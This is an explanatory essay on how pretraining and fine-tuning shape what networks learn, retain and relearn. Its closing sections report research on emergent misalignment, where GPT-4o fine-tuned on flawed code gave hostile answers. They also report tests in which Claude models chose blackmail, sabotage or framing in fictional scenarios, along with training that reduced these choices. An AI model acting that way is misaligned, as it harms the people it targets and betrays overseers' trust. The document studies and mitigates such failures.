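A change in the relative values can look useful and still mislead. If every cat in the source photographs sits on a sofa, the network may learn a strong sofa feature. It will then quickly fit a second set of photographs in which cats also appear with sofas, but fail on cats outdoors. Training speed depends on the examples in the training set, so it doesn't show whether a feature would also fit other examples.

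### What fine-tuning keeps

Jiang, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?*, tried to measure how much of a source network's knowledge survives fine-tuning. They define knowledge as interactions between parts of an input. In a sentence about someone with a green thumb, "green" and "thumb" together mean something that neither word means alone. The strength of this interaction is

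I = v(both) − v(green) − v(thumb) + v(neither)

where v is the network's confidence in the correct answer, measured as log odds, when it sees only the words in brackets. If v is 3 with both words, 0.5 with either one and 0 with neither, the interaction is 2. If the fine-tuned network has the same interaction with a strength of 1.2, then fine-tuning has kept 1.2 and discarded 0.8.

The researchers applied this measure to image networks pretrained on ImageNet and to language models fine-tuned to classify sentence sentiment. Fine-tuning discarded much of what the source networks had learned, especially the most complex interactions. But networks trained from scratch on the target data learned little of what the fine-tuned networks had kept. The fine-tuned networks also learned their final set of interactions more quickly and directly than the networks trained from scratch.

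These results link the gains in speed and accuracy to the same retained knowledge, as the shared-cause argument predicts. The link is only a correlation, because pretrained weights also differ from random ones in scale, and that difference alone can speed up learning.

### Which solutions fine-tuning finds

With few target examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly but give different predictions for new inputs. The setting the network reaches depends on its starting weights. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, worked out this dependence for diagonal linear networks, which consist of many two-weight networks side by side. They expressed it as a penalty that depends on the starting weights. Of all the solutions that fit the data, training finds the one with the smallest penalty.

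For joint training, the penalty is

2 Σ √(sₖ² + tₖ²)

where sₖ and tₖ are the strengths of feature k in the source and target tasks. If the source task already uses a feature, using it for the target as well adds little to the square root. The penalty for fine-tuning has a more complicated formula but similar extremes. For a feature that the source task hardly used, it grows roughly in proportion to t. For a feature that was much stronger in the source task, it is close to t²/s.

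These formulas give the cost of using a feature with strength 1 in the target task:

| Strength in the source task | Added cost, joint training | Cost, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none (0.001) | 2.0 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Fine-tuning and joint training both favour reusing features, but fine-tuning does so more strongly. In fine-tuning, the penalty on a new feature is about 14 times the penalty on a feature with a source strength of 1, compared with 2.4 times in joint training.

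The formulas also determine whether the network relies on a few features or many. In joint training, one new feature of strength 1 has a penalty of 2, the same as the total for two new features of strength 0.5. If the features are old and each has a source strength of 3, using two instead of one cuts the total penalty from 0.32 to 0.17. Networks therefore tend to add only a few new features but reuse many old ones, even when the target needs only some of them.

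Lippl and Lindsey proved an exact trade-off between relying on few features and reusing old ones. If the penalty rises by p% when a feature's target strength rises by 1%, and falls by r% when its source strength rises by 1%, then p − r = 1. In the diagonal network, this follows because doubling a feature's strength in both tasks doubles the penalty. Using few features requires p near 1 and strong reuse requires r near 1, so the network can't fully do both.

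It can have some of both if a feature's source strength is moderately below the strength the target needs. The network then keeps a few of its old features and drops the rest, which Lippl and Lindsey call "nested feature selection". They produced this in diagonal networks by shrinking all the weights between pretraining and fine-tuning. Small networks that replace negative values with zero did it without having their weights shrunk, probably because their features change direction slightly during fine-tuning.

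Anguita and colleagues later showed that the exact trade-off holds only for special starting weights. In general, p − r can be anything from 1 to 2, so badly chosen starting weights can lose both benefits. They also found that when the source task has too little data, small starting weights in the earlier layer can help even if the two tasks use exactly the same features, because the network can more easily correct what it learned wrongly from the source task.

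In Lippl and Lindsey's simulations with 1,000 inputs, each task depended on 40 of them and shared 20 or 30 with the other task. Fine-tuning and joint training needed fewer examples of the target task than training on it alone. They also did better than retraining only the readout, so the networks were reusing old features and adding new ones.

Fine-tuning and joint training differed when the two tasks' features were similar but not identical. During fine-tuning, a hidden unit can rotate from the source feature's direction to the target feature's. In joint training, the unit must still fit the source task, so the network needs a separate unit for each direction. When the features had a cosine similarity of 0.9, fine-tuning beat training on the target alone, while joint training did so only when target examples were scarce. With identical features and few examples, joint training beat fine-tuning.

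Lippl and Lindsey also pretrained a ResNet18 on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it to distinguish the other two. Shrinking the weights before fine-tuning improved accuracy. The fine-tuned features then varied in fewer directions than before, and nearly all of those directions came from the source network, as nested selection predicts. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, showed this pattern without rescaling, and both shrinking and enlarging its weights made it worse.

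These penalties apply to the end of training, and the experiments measured error against the number of target examples, so neither shows which method takes fewer steps. The joint-training penalty also assumes that training keeps the weights as small as possible, which is only approximately true of ordinary gradient descent.

### Learning one missing feature

Even if fine-tuning discourages new features, a network can still learn one that its source task never required. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, proved that this can take surprisingly few examples. In their setting, the target is a sum of m + 1 features, each of which takes a weighted sum of d inputs and replaces negative values with zero. Pretraining has already supplied m of these features exactly, and one spare hidden unit with tiny random weights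 has to learn the last one.

"Two-timescale" means that the readout trains much faster than the hidden layer. In the idealised version, the readout is always optimal for the current features. A hidden unit's direction then turns at a speed inversely proportional to the square of its length. A unit with a hundredth of the length turns 10,000 times as fast, so the spare unit can align with the missing feature before the others have moved.

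The number of examples this takes is proportional to d and doesn't depend on m. Learning the whole target from scratch requires at least on the order of m × d examples, because every feature has d unknown weights. With 20 old features and 500 inputs, for example, a new network has to learn 10,500 hidden-layer weights, while the fine-tuned one has to learn only 500. Fine-tuning needs fewer examples because the pretrained weights contain information that the target examples alone don't provide.

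Having more old features doesn't change the number of examples needed, but it can lengthen training. The spare unit initially turns at a rate of about 1/m, and the theorem allows for a delay proportional to m before the unit closes in on the missing feature.

The proof also requires the features to be at right angles and d to be at least some constant times m². Otherwise the spare unit may start in a region that leads to a wrong solution. Boursier and Flammarion relaxed the right-angle condition in a simulation with 20 old features, 500 inputs and 4,000 examples. Fine-tuning every layer at the same rate distorted the old features and gave poor results on new data. Retraining only the readout preserved the old features but couldn't learn the missing one. Two-timescale training and a penalty on changes to the hidden weights both did much better, but they needed substantially more epochs to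 reach their best performance.

All the methods that trained the hidden layer reached almost zero training error, so they performed differently on new data because they found different solutions. In this case, faster training led to a solution that performed worse on new data.

### Do learnable tasks share structure?

No source task can help with every possible target. Suppose a network has not yet seen three inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, so there are eight ways to assign the answers. Any set of predictions gets an average of 1.5 of the three right across all eight, whatever the network learned beforehand. David Wolpert proved a general version of this result, known as "no free lunch", in 1996.

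The theorem concerns accuracy on unseen inputs, but a similar limit can apply to speed. If an untrained kernel is equal in every direction and the source task triples it in one, a network trained from scratch can match the pretrained network's speed in that direction by using a larger learning rate. When each network uses its own largest stable rate, the pretrained network takes three times as long as the other in all the remaining directions. If the target is equally likely to lie in any direction in a 100-dimensional space, its average overlap with the favoured direction is 1%.

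Transfer works in practice because the functions people want networks to learn are a small and uneven sample of all possible functions. In *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022) tried to see how uneven this sample is. They trained networks on different groups of ImageNet classes and saved copies during training. To compare the copies, they gave each one a new readout for all 1,000 classes, built from the average features of each class. They treated each copy's probabilities for all the test pictures together as one point in a space with millions of dimensions.

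The points lay close to a very thin region of that space. Three dimensions preserved about 80% of the structure in the distances between 2,430 points, which came from networks with different source tasks and random starts. Some of this closeness is expected because every network starts by giving all classes nearly equal probabilities and moves towards the correct labels.

Ramesh and colleagues measured each network's progress on the whole of ImageNet by drawing the shortest path from equal probabilities to the correct labels and finding the point on it nearest to the network. Training only on the 118 dog classes took a network 63% as far along this path as training on all the classes did. Training on a random third of the classes took it 92% as far. The network moved further along the path as training on dogs continued, so the new readout can't account for all of its progress. Training on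 varied classes helped more with unseen classes than training on a narrow group did, which fits Collins and colleagues' proof about varied tasks.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of classes without labels, by making them produce similar features for altered versions of the same photograph. Networks trained on different pairs learned similar features, which means that much of this common structure must come from the photographs rather than the labels.

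The paths of networks trained on different tasks ran close together at first and later separated. The researchers infer that a fully trained source network may be a worse starting point than the same network earlier in its training. However, all their tasks came from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and they measured progress by how close a network's answers were to the truth, not by how many steps it needed to learn. Their results cover tasks built from the kinds of pictures that people collect and label, a much narrower set than all learnable tasks.

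### Forgotten tasks are often quick to relearn

Shared features also affect how much a network retains from old tasks. A network can give useless answers on a task it once performed well and still have most of what it needs to relearn that task.

Suppose the two-weight network has learned to output x after transfer from another task, with a = 1.27 and b = 0.79. If it is then trained to output zero for every input, it ends with a = 1 and b = 0, so it keeps the learned feature but its readout weight is zero. Its outputs are now as uninformative as a new network's, but it relearns the old task to 90% in 1.5τ instead of 5.7τ.

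If both weights start at 1 instead, they shrink together, so the network loses the feature along with the readout. This happens slowly, and the output for x = 1 takes 50τ of training towards zero to fall to 0.01. Relearning then takes 3.4τ.

In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave each connection in a network a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that decayed towards zero. They taught the network a set of associations, then disrupted them by training it on others. When they retrained it on a few of the original associations, the rest recovered too, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the changes that training on the other associations had made to the slow weights.

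A network that recovers old associations it didn't practise during retraining gives better evidence of retention than one that only relearns quickly. A network might relearn a task quickly because its weights are larger or its features are useful for many tasks, so a fair test compares its relearning speed with its speed on a new task of equal difficulty. But general features can't supply an arbitrary association that was left out of retraining.

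Deeb and Roger (2024) used the same logic in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They fine-tuned language models on some of the facts that earlier training was meant to remove. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on other removed facts, which the models couldn't have worked out from the fine-tuning data, so the earlier training had mostly hidden the information rather than erased it.

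Davari and colleagues (2022) found in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* that training a new readout on an image network often recovers much of the accuracy lost on old tasks. Both the old answers and the features behind them can therefore remain in a network after its performance collapses. Neither study measured whether relearning an old task takes fewer steps than learning a new one.

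### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Training a language model on one narrow task can also make its answers to unrelated questions worse. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, which the original model never did. This broad change didn't occur when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. Since the code was the same in both cases, the model must have learned something about the intention behind it.

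Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation later that year in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with malicious characters in the pretraining text, which became stronger after this kind of fine-tuning. Strengthening it artificially produced harmful answers, and suppressing it reduced them. Lippl and Lindsey's results suggest that fine-tuning might use such a feature because strengthening an existing one can be easier than building a new one that applies only to code. This is an analogy, since their proofs cover much simpler networks.

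Desirable conduct can also spread, depending on the training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Claude, Anthropic's language model. The main tests put the model in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases.

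The obvious remedy was to train the model on examples of good behaviour in similar situations. About 10,000 such examples reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

A very different dataset did equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the model gives careful advice, but the model never faces a dilemma itself or takes any action. Training on this data also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, where training on imitations of the test had helped less. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for its conduct, the rate was 19%.

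In another experiment, training on documents about those principles, mixed with stories about AIs behaving well, lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general character from such texts, though they can't fully explain why the method works.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Existing benchmarks could measure these failures, which makes them easier to correct than unfamiliar ones.

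In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic is more cautious. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the successes, since Kutasov and colleagues found the same narrowness when they trained on imitations of their test, and they developed their better methods through many attempts.

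None of these studies tests whether earlier training makes a later task faster to learn. They measure how often a model behaves in a certain way in situations outside its training, after a given amount of training. Kutasov and colleagues came closest to measuring speed in a reinforcement learning experiment. When they added descriptions of software tools that the model never needed to ordinary conversations, its scores on the fictional dilemmas improved in fewer training steps. But the model wasn't training on those dilemmas, so the result shows how quickly good conduct spread to them, not how quickly the model could have learned it by training on them.
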